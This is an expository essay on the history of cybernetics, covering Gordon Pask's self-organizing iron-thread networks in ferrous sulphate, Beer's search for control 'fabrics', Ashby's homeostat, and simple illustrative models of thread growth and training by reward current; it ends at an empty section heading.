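# Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear and the self-organizing cybernetic devices of the 1950s

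## What Pask and Beer were trying to build

The English cybernetician Gordon Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer wanted to build a machine that could cope with events its maker had not planned for. In the late 1950s Pask grew networks of iron threads in a solution of ferrous sulphate and rewarded them with extra electric current. He reported that one network came to distinguish two sound frequencies, although he had built no sound sensor into it. Beer looked for similar material among living things, and tried to use water fleas, single-celled organisms and whole ponds as controllers.

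Pask and Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, and the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) likened it to steersmanship in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Its central idea is feedback, in which the effects of a system's actions return to it as input and change what it does next. In a room with a thermostat, falling temperature bends a metal strip, which closes a switch and turns on the heater. The warmer air then bends the strip back until the switch opens.

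The thermostat's strip is a sensor, meaning a part whose state depends on some variable outside the system and affects what the system does. It is also a designed input channel, a route by which the designer intended information to enter. In most machines, sensors are also designed input channels, but they don't have to be. A hard knock on the thermostat's casing may also close the switch, even though nobody designed it to detect knocks.

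### The two men

Pask (1928–1996) studied geology and mining before he went to Cambridge in 1949 to read medicine, but he left with a degree in physiology. Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* describes how he read Wiener there and began building machines with Robin McKinnon-Wood, a physicist. According to Glanville and Scott's *About Gordon Pask* (2001), the pair founded System Research Ltd in 1953 with Sheila McKinnon-Wood and Elizabeth Poole, who married Pask three years later. The London company tried to make a living from learning machines. One of them, SAKI, trained operators of the keyboards that punched holes in data cards. It timed the trainee on each key, then gave fewer hints and less time on the keys the trainee had mastered.

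Beer (1926–2002) came to cybernetics through the steel industry. After serving in the army in India, he joined Samuel Fox, a United Steel subsidiary in Sheffield, in 1949. There he set up a group for operational research, which uses quantitative models to plan practical work such as production runs. Pickering records in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010) that Beer read Wiener in 1950 and that from 1956 to 1961 he headed United Steel's Operational Research and Cybernetics Group, which had more than seventy scientific staff.

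Beer thought operational research suited systems that people could know and predict, such as the stock in a warehouse. He called the economy, the brain and the company exceedingly complex, because he doubted that anyone would ever describe them fully. Managers still had to control a company, however. Engineers of the time were proposing automatic factories in which machines would run other machines and move materials between them without human labour. Beer told a symposium at the University of Illinois in 1960 that such a factory would be like a dog with its spinal cord cut off from the higher levels of its brain. It would keep its reflexes but would not survive a radical change in the market. He wanted to supply the missing brain. Its inputs would be conventional figures for supplies, orders, finance and the state of the plant, but nobody could write down beforehand the right response to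 every combination of them.

Pask and Beer met in the early 1950s and worked together for the rest of the decade. Beer would travel down from Sheffield and work with Pask for most of the night.

### Ashby's homeostat

Pask and Beer started from the homeostat, a machine Ashby had built to test a theory about how animals adapt. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes it in full. The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with a voltage across it, so the wire picks up a voltage that depends on how far the magnet has swung. The unit converts this into an output current roughly proportional to the swing. Each unit sends its current to the other three, where it passes through a coil and pushes the magnet. Before reaching each coil, the current passes through a commutator, which sets the direction of the push, and a potentiometer,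 which sets its strength.

Some settings of these components bring the magnets back to the centre whenever an operator displaces them, while others make each push lead to a larger one, so the magnets move further and further from the centre. Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 settings and took their values from a published table of random numbers, where a conventional designer would have calculated the good settings and wired them in. A relay moves a unit's switch to its next position only while that unit's magnet stands far from the centre, at about 45 degrees. The four switches give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

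When a combination is bad, a magnet swings past its limit and its switch begins stepping through others. Once a combination brings the magnet back, the relay opens and the switch stops, leaving that combination in place. In one run with a single unit, the operator reversed a connection so that the unit's corrections pushed the wrong way, and the next switch position happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, three positions failed and the fourth worked.

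Ashby called this property ultrastability. An ultrastable system changes its own parameters until its essential variables, here the positions of the magnets, return within their limits. He illustrated the difference from ordinary stability with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If its connections to the ailerons were reversed, an ordinary automatic pilot would keep making a small roll larger. A homeostat with the same reversed connections would do so only until the roll was large enough to start its switches.

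The homeostat's stepping is a crude optimizer. An optimizer is any process, such as selection, training or rewarded growth, that changes a system so that it scores better on some measure. The homeostat's measure has two values, inside the limits and outside them, and its changes are blind. Ashby argued that blind change is enough if something rejects the bad results and keeps the good ones.

He also tested the machine with complications that no one had thought of until after it was built. In one test he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so they had to move together. The magnets became unstable, the switches stepped, and the machine found new settings that held the magnets steady. These settings worked only with the fibre in place, and when the operator removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again. Ashby thought this inevitable. Countless conditions act on any machine,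 and its builder takes most of them for granted. A search that stops only at stability will stop at settings that are stable under all of those conditions, including the ones nobody listed.

Pask and Beer wanted to know whether a machine could adapt to a disturbance its designer never foresaw, a question Bird and Di Paolo trace to this work. The homeostat's response to the glass fibre suggests that it can, up to a point. But the fibre affected the homeostat only by changing how the magnets moved. A noise that did not move the magnets could not start the switches, however important it was, and no amount of stepping would have given the machine a way to register it. Beer later remembered that he and Pask had talked about "the limiting framework of ultrastability" on the night they first tried to get a thread network to respond to sound.

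### Counting the responses

Beer took a second idea from Ashby, the law of requisite variety. Suppose six different things can go wrong in a rolling mill, and each needs its own remedy. A controller with only four remedies can fix at most four of them. To fix all six, it needs at least six remedies.

*Variety* in this sense is the number of distinct possibilities, which Ashby usually measured by its logarithm. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Principia Cybernetica, gives the law in this form:

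V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) the variety left over in the essential variables. K stands for buffering, the part of the disturbance that the surroundings absorb without any action by the controller. In the mill, with no buffering and logarithms to base 2, the disturbances have a variety of about 2.58 and the responses a variety of 2. At least 0.58 remains, which corresponds to 1.5 outcomes. The number of outcomes must be whole, so there are at least two, the one the manager wants and one he does not. Better components would not change this, because the controller would still have too few responses.

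A real steelworks can go wrong in far more than six ways, and nobody can list them all. Beer concluded that the controller would need enormous variety from the start. He rejected electrical and electronic systems early on because an engineer has to design them in detail, and the detail restricts what they can do. He wanted what he called a fabric, a material or population that organizes itself and could be coupled to a task. His aim was "to constrain a high-variety fabric rather than to fabricate one by blueprint". This search led to his trials with animals and ponds.

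This is not a very strong argument against circuits. The homeostat consisted of valves, relays and switches, and it had hundreds of thousands of settings that no one had designed individually. Variety is also only a minimum requirement. A controller needs the right state to follow each disturbance, and having a vast number of possible states, as a tank of pond water does, does not ensure this. Beer and Pask saw this second difficulty, since they also required that a fabric's behaviour could be effectively coupled to another system.

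### The bad valve

Pask had a different and better objection to ordinary circuits, which concerned the kinds of thing a circuit can respond to. A valve, the vacuum tube that amplified signals in the electronics of the period, is specified only to turn an electrical input into a stronger electrical output. A real valve may also respond slightly to temperature or vibration. In *The Natural History of Networks* (1960), Pask observed that engineers count this as a defect, and wrote that such a valve is "to this extent a bad valve".

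He used the term reference frame for the set of variables that an observer treats as relevant. An engineer designing an electronic computer works in an electrical reference frame, in which voltages and currents matter and heat and movement are imperfections to disregard. The considerable benefit is that the engineer can point to any component and say what it does. The drawback is that the machine cannot use temperature, even where responding to it would help the machine do its job.

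Pask went on to argue that a self-organizing system cannot fit into a single reference frame. He held that such a system uses every method of organization its materials allow, whether chemical, electrical or mechanical, so its maker cannot sort the inputs into relevant and irrelevant beforehand. He presented this as a point of logic, but it seems to follow mainly from what he chose to call self-organizing, since the homeostat reorganized itself quite well with specified parts. It is still true, more narrowly, that a system cannot later adapt to use a sensitivity its designer has suppressed.

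Pask's earlier work shows how much a machine can adapt while its inputs stay fixed. In 1953 he built the first Musicolour, a light show that responded to live musicians, and he and his colleagues developed it over the next four years. A microphone and amplifier passed the sound to up to eight filters. Each filter picked out one feature, such as a band of frequencies or, in later versions, the rhythm or how sharply notes began. A threshold device behind each filter output 1 if the signal was strong enough and 0 otherwise. The threshold moved towards the average of the incoming signal, so a long-held note soon stopped having any effect.

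These outputs determined when the lights came on. The filter settings determined which pattern or colour appeared, and the machine kept changing those settings. If the musicians repeated themselves, it changed the settings in a way that tended to make the lights more varied. Pask did not fix which sounds went with which patterns. The musicians established the pairings as they played, and Bird and Di Paolo report that performers found they could train the machine to a visual style that suited them.

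Each filter had eight possible settings, so the largest version had 8⁸ combinations, or nearly 16.8 million, over forty times as many as the homeostat. All of them were ways of analysing sound. Pask had chosen the microphone and the features that the filters could extract, so a dancer who crossed the stage in silence could not affect the lights.

SAKI had a similar restriction, with a keyboard in place of the microphone. Bird and Di Paolo contrast both machines with the "organic" controllers that Pask wanted to make next. In these, the machine's relation to its surroundings, including what it treated as an input, would develop along with the rest of it. Iron threads in ferrous sulphate were a candidate because vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields all affect them slightly, and because Pask did not have to decide in advance which of these effects was a fault.

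### The order of events

Bird and Di Paolo date the night of the first sound experiment to 1956 or 1957, relying on a memoir Beer published in 2001. Pask and McKinnon-Wood gave up Musicolour in 1957 to concentrate on developing their teaching machines commercially. In November 1958 Pask presented "Physical Analogues to the Growth of a Concept" at the National Physical Laboratory's symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes in Teddington. The proceedings came out in 1959, according to the bibliography *Gordon Pask Publications*. Pask wrote "The Natural History of Networks" for a 1959 conference on self-organizing systems, and the conference volume came out in 1960. "The Natural History of Networks" gives an account of the bad valve and describes a thread network in detail. Pask's accounts were therefore printed within about four years of the first sound experiment, while Beer's memoir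 appeared more than forty years after it.

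## How iron threads grow in ferrous sulphate solution

The basic apparatus was a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with several small platinum electrodes in it. Ferrous sulphate is a pale green iron salt that separates in water into iron ions, each with two positive charges, and sulphate ions, each with two negative charges. Pask connected the electrodes to a supply that could deliver only a limited current. Bird and Di Paolo describe how threads of metallic iron then tended to form between the electrodes, along the lines where the current was strongest.

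The version in Pask's 1960 paper also had an amplifier behind each electrode. Each amplifier stored charge drawn from a shared network of resistors and capacitors, and occasionally released it through its electrode as a pulse, which Pask called a trial. During a trial the electrode fed direct current into the solution, and between trials it could draw current out. An alternating signal accompanied the pulse. Other electrodes could pick up this signal while they were drawing current, and it could prompt their amplifiers to make trials too. An amplifier that made too many trials drained the nearest part of the supply network, which reduced the amplifier's gain.

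The threads carried signals from one amplifier to another. Because iron conducts far better than the liquid around it, they also changed where the next threads would grow.

### Deposition and dissolution

At a negative electrode, an iron ion gains two electrons and becomes an atom of solid iron:

Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻ → Fe

Acid in the solution undoes this. Hydrogen ions take electrons from the metal, the iron returns to the solution, and hydrogen gas forms:

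Fe + 2H⁺ → Fe²⁺ + H₂

Platinum suits the electrodes because it hardly reacts. The positive electrodes therefore do not dissolve, but reactions at their surface make the solution more corrosive. Ferrous ions lose another electron there and become ferric ions, Fe³⁺, which also dissolve metallic iron. At higher voltages, water splits there and releases oxygen and more acid.

A thread lasts only while iron deposits on it at least as fast as it dissolves. Pask described a stable thread as a balance between these two processes, and said that it had to pass enough current, suitably distributed, to stay intact. The distribution matters because iron deposits only where current crosses from the liquid into the metal, not where it flows along the inside of a thread. Once a thread has bridged two electrodes, most of the current can stay inside it, so the acid will probably eat through it somewhere. The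 current then has to cross the liquid at the break, where new iron can deposit.

### An hour's growth

Faraday's law gives the mass of metal that a current can deposit:

m = I t M / (z F)

Here I is the current, t the time, M the molar mass of iron (55.8 grams per mole), z the number of electrons needed to reduce each iron ion (2), and F the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs). The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from Pask's records.

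A current of 1 milliamp carries 3.6 coulombs in an hour. It can deposit 3.6 × 55.8 / (2 × 96,485) = 0.00104 grams of iron, or about 1 milligram. At iron's density of 7.87 milligrams per cubic millimetre, this fills 0.132 cubic millimetres, enough for a solid thread 0.1 mm thick and about 17 mm long.

The calculation gives an upper limit, because some of the current will produce hydrogen instead of iron and the acid will dissolve some of the metal. The thread's thickness affects its length much more than these losses do. If the thread were only 0.01 mm thick, the same current would supply enough iron for about 28 mm every minute, which is fast enough to see.

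The resistance of the thicker thread would be about 0.2 ohms. A column of solution of the same size would have a resistance of about 1.1 million ohms, about five million times as much, assuming a conductivity of 2 siemens per metre. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because current in the liquid can spread through the whole dish. A slab of the same solution 17 mm long, 20 mm wide and 5 mm deep has a resistance of about 85 ohms, which is still about 400 times that of the thread, even though the thread has less than a ten-thousandth of the slab's cross-section.

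A thread attached to a negative electrode has such low resistance that its voltage is nearly the same along its whole length, so it effectively extends the electrode to its tip. The tip is closer to the positive electrode than the rest of the metal is, so current through the liquid converges on it. More iron deposits there, the tip advances, and the current converges on it even more strongly. A stub starting to grow next to the thread receives less current than it would without the thread. Where iron grows next therefore depends on which electrodes are switched on and on all the iron already present. Pask compared the result to a developing embryo, in which each part grows in surroundings that the other parts have made.

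### Two threads sharing a current

A small model shows how a limited supply can turn a slight difference between two threads into a complete one. This too is an illustration, with constants chosen for easy arithmetic. Let g₁ and g₂ be the conductances of the two threads, and suppose that they share a total current I in proportion to conductance:

Iᵢ = I gᵢ / (g₁ + g₂)

Each conductance then changes at the rate

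dgᵢ/dt = a(Iᵢ)ᵖ − b gᵢ

The first term stands for growth and the second for dissolution. The constants a and b set their speeds, and p sets how steeply growth rises with current.

With p = 2 and a = b = I = 1, two equal threads each carry a current of 0.5 and grow at a rate of 0.5² = 0.25. Growth balances dissolution when each thread's conductance is 0.25, so an equal split can persist in principle.

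If the conductances are instead slightly unequal, at 0.275 and 0.225, the currents are 0.55 and 0.45. The thicker thread grows at a rate of 0.3025 and dissolves at 0.275, so it gains. The thinner one grows at 0.2025 and dissolves at 0.225, so it shrinks. More current then shifts to the thicker thread, and this continues until its conductance is 1 and the other's is 0. A new thread cannot easily displace the surviving one. With a conductance of 0.01, it would get about 1% of the current, grow at a rate of about 0.0001 and dissolve at 0.01.

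The result depends on p. If x is the first thread's share of the current and G is the total conductance, the ratio of the two conductances changes according to

d ln(g₁/g₂)/dt = (a Iᵖ / G) [xᵖ⁻¹ − (1 − x)ᵖ⁻¹]

Dissolution does not affect the ratio between the two threads, because it shrinks both by the same proportion. When p is greater than 1, the thread with the larger share increases its share. When p is 1, the ratio stays constant, and when p is less than 1, the threads become more equal.

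Faraday's law on its own suggests p = 1. Twice the current deposits twice as much iron, which adds twice as much conductance to a thread of fixed length. Something else has to favour the larger thread, and the most likely candidate is the shrinking gap ahead of its tip. Until a thread has crossed the dish, most of the resistance along its path is in the remaining liquid. Shortening the gap from 10 mm to 9 mm raises the conductance of the path by about 11%, whereas shortening it from 2 mm to 1 mm doubles it. A thread that is ahead therefore gains more from each millimetre of growth. This is a reason to expect p to be above 1 while threads are crossing the dish, but not to choose 2 in particular.

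Pask reached a related conclusion without these equations. He argued that a network with uniform connections and equally active amplifiers is generally in an unstable equilibrium, where it is most sensitive to any disturbance that breaks the uniformity. The equal split in the model is a simple case of such an equilibrium.

The model's worst omission is geometry: its threads have no positions, so they cannot branch, touch, block each other's current or turn towards a new electrode. It also ignores bubbles, movement of the liquid, local changes in acidity and the pulses from the amplifiers. It does show how a dish could have a memory, because with the same constants either thread may end up with all the current, depending on which was ahead earlier.

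### Forks, old settings and cuts

Pask's 1960 paper illustrates thread growth with four drawings. In the first, a thread grows between two electrodes, *d* and *e*, and many fine branches sprout from its tip. Bird and Di Paolo explain that the branches extend in many directions and most dissolve, but the one that follows the path of greatest current remains. Pask called this growth by successive trial. A branch that points the wrong way receives too little current to last, so the word "trial" need not imply any judgement by the thread.

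Pask then added a third electrode, *f*, and the thread could fork. Forking is likely when neither of two directions offers the current a clearly easier path. In a real dish, both branches can continue to receive current because their tips grow apart into different regions of liquid, each with its own electrode ahead. The two-thread model would allow only one branch to survive in this case.

In the next drawing, *f* is switched off again, leaving only *d* and *e* on, as at the start. The thread did not develop as it had then, because the earlier use of *f* had left iron in the dish, which altered the paths available to the current. Someone who knew only the present electrode settings could not have predicted the growth.

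Bird and Di Paolo describe the same kind of memory in whole networks. When the experimenter redistributes the current among the electrodes, an established network begins to break down and a different one slowly forms. If the experimenter then restores the original distribution, the network tends to regrow its original structure. The longer the original network grew stably, the more slowly it breaks down and the more quickly it regrows.

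Leftover metal explains this fairly well. An older network has accumulated more iron, so the acid takes longer to remove it, and whatever remains gives the returning current a low-resistance path. The model would reproduce this effect only up to a point, because its surviving thread stops thickening once its conductance reaches 1. For age to matter beyond that, iron would have to keep accumulating, perhaps by thickening old threads or adding side connections.

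Threads also competed for the limited supply of current, but they did not always eliminate each other. According to Bird and Di Paolo, several unstable structures growing close together could merge into one that lasted. Pask gave a theoretical reason why merging might help. If the current is limited per unit of volume, a structure that spreads into new territory gains access to more of it, and amplifiers that extend the connected region together do better than amplifiers acting alone. This advantage disappears if the whole dish has one fixed supply.

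In other trials Pask placed barriers in the dish, and threads grew over them. The growth mechanism already described probably explains this, although it looks like problem-solving. If the solution covers a barrier, current can flow over the top and deposit iron along the way. A thread cannot grow where there is no solution, and Pask treated the edge of the solution as the most primitive kind of boundary between a network and its environment.

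The most striking demonstration was the repair of a cut thread. After a cut, iron deposits on the negative tip of the piece still attached to the negative electrode. The end facing it across the gap is relatively positive, so iron dissolves from it. The same current passes through both ends, so if there are no side reactions, one end loses as much iron as the other gains. If the pieces were equally thick, the gap would stay the same width and move along the thread towards the positive electrode. It would close only when the growing piece reached that electrode, which is platinum and does not dissolve.

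Beer remembered a night when he and Pask cut sections out of threads. In Bird and Di Paolo's retelling, the gap moved from the anode (the positive electrode) to the cathode (the negative one), but Pask's account implies the opposite direction. Pask's direction fits the chemistry better, and a mix-up of the electrodes' names would explain the disagreement.

In Pask's last drawing, the damaged thread has branches leading to both *e* and *f*, but only *d* and *f* are switched on. In an empty dish, these settings would produce growth only between *d* and *f*. Here both branches regenerate, because the metal left from the old thread has changed the electric field around it.

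These observations are good evidence that a thread network can retain traces of past conditions and repair itself, although the descriptions omit how often either happened and how long it took. Bird and Di Paolo call the return to an old structure an elementary form of learning. This is generous, because a river that returns to its old bed after a flood has a memory in the same sense, and nobody would say it had learned a task.

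Learning a task requires a standard for judging results, and none of these demonstrations had one. The network regrew whatever had been there before and would have restored a useless or harmful connection just as readily. To train a network, Pask had to make extra current depend on what the network did.

### Measurements on polymer dendrites

In 2026, researchers measured several of these effects in filaments of PEDOT, a conductive plastic. They grew the filaments by applying voltage pulses between gold electrodes in a liquid containing small molecules called EDOT. These molecules lose electrons at a positive electrode and link together into PEDOT, which extends into the liquid as branching filaments called dendrites. Unlike iron threads, which grow from the negative electrode and dissolve when their current stops, PEDOT dendrites grow from the positive electrode and remain when the voltage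 is off. With an alternating voltage, each electrode is positive in turn, so dendrites grow from both.

*Storing Sensor Events in the Interconnection Strength of Conducting Polymer Dendrites* (Baron, Hafsi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to the two-thread model. They placed three gold wires 240 micrometres apart around a drop of solution. Two wires served as inputs and the third as a shared output. One input had a 46,600-ohm resistor in series with it, and the other had a 177,000-ohm resistor. They applied the same alternating voltage to both inputs and paused after 10, 50 and 100 seconds of growth to measure the impedance (opposition to alternating current) of each path.

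At every pause, the dendrite behind the smaller resistor was bulkier, and its path had a lower impedance at low frequencies. The difference between the paths seemed to increase slightly as they grew. The electrical advantage had produced a lasting difference in structure, as one would expect from iron threads, but neither dendrite stopped the other from growing.

This does not match the model with p = 2, in which the weaker thread disappears. The results probably differ because the experiment lacked both of the model's sources of competition. Its power supply fixed the voltage, not the total current, so one dendrite could draw more current without leaving less for the other. A dendrite with less current also grew more slowly but did not dissolve. Positive feedback alone is therefore not enough to eliminate a weaker connection. Pask's dish also had a limited current and an acid solution, which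 may have mattered as much as the growth of the threads.

Baron and colleagues then replaced the resistor in a two-wire circuit with a film whose impedance falls sharply in water vapour. Without the vapour, almost all the voltage dropped across the film, and no dendrite grew in 12 minutes. When they held the film over water, a dendrite connected the wires in less than two minutes. The connection therefore recorded the film's exposure to vapour. But the researchers had chosen the film and wired it into the circuit, so the dendrite stored a sensor's output and did not become a sensor itself. They describe a junction with two inputs as a write-once memory. The solution dissolves an iron thread, so the thread is easier to erase but needs current to preserve what it has stored.

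Geometry, the largest omission from the model, strongly affected growth in a second set of experiments. Baron, Cechosz and colleagues (2026), in *Sprouting Fields of Conducting Polymer Dendrites as Evolving Organic Electrochemical Frameworks*, grew dendrites between two plates 150 micrometres apart. An insulating film covered the lower plate except at an array of round openings, which acted as separate electrodes. With openings 20 micrometres wide and no more than 50 micrometres apart, the polymer stayed inside them as a coating. At a spacing of 150 micrometres, several filaments grew from every opening, and at 300 micrometres the filaments had more branches.

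Fewer dendrites grew when the researchers also patterned the opposite electrode, the upper plate, with matching openings. When the two sets of openings lined up, some dendrites were short and thick and others were long and thin. When the researchers shifted one set sideways, they saw only long, thin ones.

The voltage also made the liquid circulate in small cells, and dendrites tended to start at the boundaries between them. If something similar happened in ferrous sulphate, the electrode voltages alone would not have been enough to predict where a thread would begin.

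The same study supports Pask's view that a network can go on changing after its parts have connected. In one recording, dendrites appeared to reach the opposite plate in about 20 seconds. In a separate run, the researchers stopped every minute to measure the impedance at low frequencies. It fell from 137,000 ohms after one minute to 77,000 after two and 44,000 after three, then rose to 106,000 after four. Their video showed no sign of new dendrites after the first minute, so they suggested the existing ones had thickened. They thought broken filaments might have caused the later rise, and that breaking filaments might be a way to reset connections. But Pask's threads could regrow across a break, and this kind of reset would be useful only if the connection stayed broken until it was needed again.

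Other researchers want to use dendrites as adjustable links between artificial neurons, which are circuits that produce electrical pulses somewhat like nerve cells do. *SOMA* (2026) describes a printed neuron and a dendrite grown on the same base. Voltage pulses could change the dendrite's conductivity after it had grown, so a link could be strengthened or weakened without replacing it. The paper proposes that future networks grow such links between unconnected neurons that are active at the same time.

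## How Pask trained a network by controlling its current

In the model Pask described in 1960, a trainer judged a thread network's results and controlled only the total current available to it. When the results were good, the trainer raised the current.

### How the amplifiers worked together

An amplifier sometimes made a trial unprompted, but usually a signal from another amplifier set it off. The signal carried much less energy than the pulse it triggered. Each amplifier had a refractory interval, a short pause that helped it separate the effects of its own pulse from the signals of other amplifiers. Without the pause, it might have kept responding to its own pulses.

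When amplifier A makes a trial, iron grows at the electrodes drawing current. The alternating signal travels more easily along threads than through the liquid, so an amplifier with a good thread connection to A is more likely to respond. If amplifier B responds, its pulse adds iron elsewhere and passes a signal on. Existing threads therefore influence where new threads grow by affecting which amplifiers become active.

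Pask pointed out that the amplifiers could also inhibit one another, either when one used up charge in the supply network that its neighbour needed or when the threads developed connections that had the same effect.

For the network to do a job, Pask proposed connecting some electrodes to sensors and others to devices that act on the environment. Suppose the job is to keep a tank of water between 40 and 45°C. A thermometer sends a signal to one electrode, and another electrode operates a heater. The network's activity changes the temperature, which changes the thermometer's signal, and this loop may settle into any of several stable patterns, including one that leaves the water cold. The trainer therefore raises the current only when the water is in the right range. Pask claimed that even a procedure this simple would produce a control mechanism "by natural selection".

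### What the extra current does

The two-thread competition model shows why this might work and why it might not. In it, each thread grows at a rate equal to the square of its current and dissolves at a rate equal to its conductance. With a total current I of 1 and conductances of 0.275 and 0.225, the thicker thread is growing and the thinner one is disappearing.

If the trainer raises I to 1.2, the threads carry currents of 0.66 and 0.54. The thicker one now gains 0.66² − 0.275 = 0.1606, and the thinner one gains 0.54² − 0.225 = 0.0666. The thinner thread, which was disappearing, now grows again, although more slowly than the thicker one. As both threads thicken, dissolution increases until the thinner one shrinks again. Eventually the thicker thread carries all the current and reaches a conductance of 1.2² = 1.44 instead of 1.

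The extra current has made the surviving thread 44% more conductive, but it has not changed which thread survives. This is a problem for the trainer if the thinner thread was the useful one.

Timing can solve this problem, because the amplifiers work in pulses and two threads need not carry current at the same moment. Suppose the threads take turns carrying the whole current, each for half the time, and each turn is much shorter than the time iron takes to grow or dissolve. With I at 1, each thread grows at an average rate of 0.5 and settles at a conductance of 0.5. Now suppose the good outcome occurs only during the first thread's turns, and the trainer raises I to 1.2 during those turns and returns it to 1 afterwards. The first thread settles at 0.5 × 1.2² = 0.72, while the second stays at 0.5.

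The trainer has favoured the first thread without needing to know it exists. But a trainer who always rewards one turn late will favour the second thread by the same amount, and any useless thread that carries current during the rewarded turns will benefit too. Pask made the general point that extra current develops only the mechanisms that are active when it arrives, so a trainer who wants a particular mechanism to become dominant must be able to tell when it is active.

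In this version of the model, the second thread never disappears. In a real network it might eventually disappear, because a thicker thread carries signals better and could make its amplifiers fire more often, giving that thicker thread more turns. Whether this happens would depend on how the amplifiers are connected, and Pask did not work it out.

### Reward as permission to grow

Pask used "reward" to mean giving a network "permission to develop", by letting it build more thread and bring more amplifiers into the system. The trainer did not specify what the network should build, because that depended on its existing structure. Pask warned that this differed from the psychologist's use of the word, in which a rat rewarded with food for pressing a lever is expected to press it more often.

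Pask therefore rewarded a network for its result, however the network achieved it. In the tank example, one network might switch the heater off whenever the thermometer's signal rises. Another might ignore the thermometer and run the heater for ten minutes in every hour, which happens to suit the room's temperature. Both keep the water in range and receive the extra current, so the trainer would have no reason to prefer the first until the weather changed.

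The contrast with the rat is less sharp than Pask made it, since a thicker thread also makes the rewarded activity more likely to recur. But food makes a rat more likely to repeat some of the things it can already do, whereas extra current can also add parts to the network that let it do new things. Pask thought these parts could include new sensors. He also thought the same kind of reward could work in a computer program such as Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition program by the American computer scientist Oliver Selfridge that consisted of many small processes called demons. The reward there would have to be permission to take over more storage or to copy a demon.

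Leaving the means open makes the result harder to understand. Pask conceded that a conventional scientist would find the network unsatisfactory, because it would learn what the scientist wanted but he could not tell how it learned, how to reward it or how large it was.

### Two kinds of observer

Pask called this scientist a specialized observer, someone who keeps to one reference frame, such as the electrical one, and assumes there is a fixed truth about the system to discover. The observer needs a single frame to combine the results of many experiments, each of which tests only a small part of his theory.

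This method works well for some kinds of ignorance. Pask (1961), in *The Cybernetics of Evolutionary Processes and of Self Organising Systems*, gave the example of a panel of coloured lamps that runs through four states in a fixed cycle. An observer looking through a red filter cannot tell the colours apart, so he sees only two states, A and B, in the repeating order A, A, B, B. If he considers only the present state, the panel seems to behave randomly, because A is followed equally often by A and by B. He can predict the next state if he removes the filter, or if he leaves it on and remembers the previous state, since an A that follows a B always leads to another A, and an A that follows an A always leads to B.

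More careful observation can resolve uncertainty when the observer is already looking at the right things. Pask called it structural uncertainty when the observer does not know what to look at. For example, a child psychologist might plan to study how a child uses building blocks, but the child loses interest and picks up a toy car. The psychologist then has to change what he is measuring, because more accurate measurements of the blocks would not help.

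Pask called someone who works this way a natural historian. He was thinking of people who train animals, or who know a rabbit run almost by playing the part of a rabbit. An elephant trainer might learn to give the elephant a bun when its trunk droops and to pat its head every day. Both help make the elephant stand up, but no single theory of elephants connects them the way the theory of gases connects pressure and temperature. The trainer knows how to deal with the elephant but can't say precisely how it works.

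In the 1960 paper, Pask tried to put this into symbols. The natural historian sorts his actions into groups he treats as equivalent, and does the same with the network states he can recognize. His groupings are consistent where equivalent actions produce equivalent states. With the elephant, he might treat the bun and the pat as equivalent if both were followed by something he counted as standing up. Let *b* be the number of actions and states for which the groupings are consistent. He keeps changing the groupings and prefers those with a higher *b*.

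He can also raise *b* by changing the network. If he rewards it whenever its responses fit his groupings, the mechanisms behind those responses grow, and the groupings then apply more widely. Pask expected this kind of search to succeed much faster than one in which only the observer changed. This seems plausible, but a high *b* at the end is poor evidence that the observer understood the network at the beginning, because he may have trained it to fit his groupings.

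### The observer with four meters

Pask's 1958 paper, "Physical Analogues to the Growth of a Concept", had already described a demonstration of the choice between watching a system and interacting with it. He connected a network of heat-sensitive resistors to a thread dish and gave an observer four meters for making sense of the system. The observer could take many passive readings, or fewer readings that drew current and so changed the system.

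The resistance of a heat-sensitive resistor depends on its temperature, and any current through it warms it, so a reading that draws current can alter the resistance it is supposed to measure. In the dish, the same current can also affect where iron grows. A passive reading avoids these effects but shows only what the system happens to be doing. To see how the system reacts, the observer can take a reading that draws current, but this slightly changes the system being measured.

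Pask claimed that the observers who interacted with the system succeeded, but he did not report how many observers tried each method or how many failed. The claim is believable, because even in ordinary science an experimenter who can change the conditions usually learns faster than one who can only watch. Without these numbers, it is hard to know how large the advantage was. It is also unclear whether the interacting observers understood the system better or had pushed it into a simpler state. This may not have mattered much to Pask, since a natural historian wants a system he can work with.

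### Replacing the human trainer

Training by a person who kept an objective in mind would be slow and hard to describe exactly. Pask's automatic trainer was a trial-making servomechanism, a type of machine that the British physicist Donald MacKay had proposed. A servomechanism uses feedback to bring about a chosen result. The trainer had a capacitor for each combination of input and decision, and the capacitor's charge represented the average reward that had followed that decision when that input was present.

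With three possible inputs and two possible decisions, for example, the trainer would need six capacitors. Suppose one of them holds an average of 0.4, and each new reward moves the charge a tenth of the way towards that reward's value. A reward of 1 raises the charge to 0.46, while a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.36. After enough trials the trainer can favour whichever decision has the higher average for the input it is receiving.

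In the trainer, reward has the ordinary meaning that Pask rejected for the thread network. It strengthens a particular response to a particular input, and the designer has to list all the inputs and responses beforehand.

In 1960 Pask also reported that an adaptive teaching machine could replace the human natural historian and train a self-organizing system. He called this an empirical confirmation of the theory but gave no figures. His teaching machine SAKI also stored its record of the trainee on capacitors. Bird and Di Paolo explain that each capacitor charged from a correct response until the next item appeared, so a quick answer left a larger charge.

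If the report is right, it weakens part of Pask's argument. A teaching machine is a learning machine with finite capacity and fixed inputs, so it cannot change reference frames as an elephant trainer can. Interaction would then be enough to train a network, at least for some tasks, and being able to change reference frames would be helpful but not necessary.

Pask's experience with SAKI is also a reason for caution about training through one overall variable. According to Bird and Di Paolo, a prototype made every item in an exercise harder or easier together, depending on the trainee's average performance. Trainees swung between finding the task too easy and too difficult, so Pask had to make the machine adjust each item separately. The trainer of a thread network has a similar problem, because changing the total current affects good and bad connections together unless they are active at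 different times.

### Newell's questions

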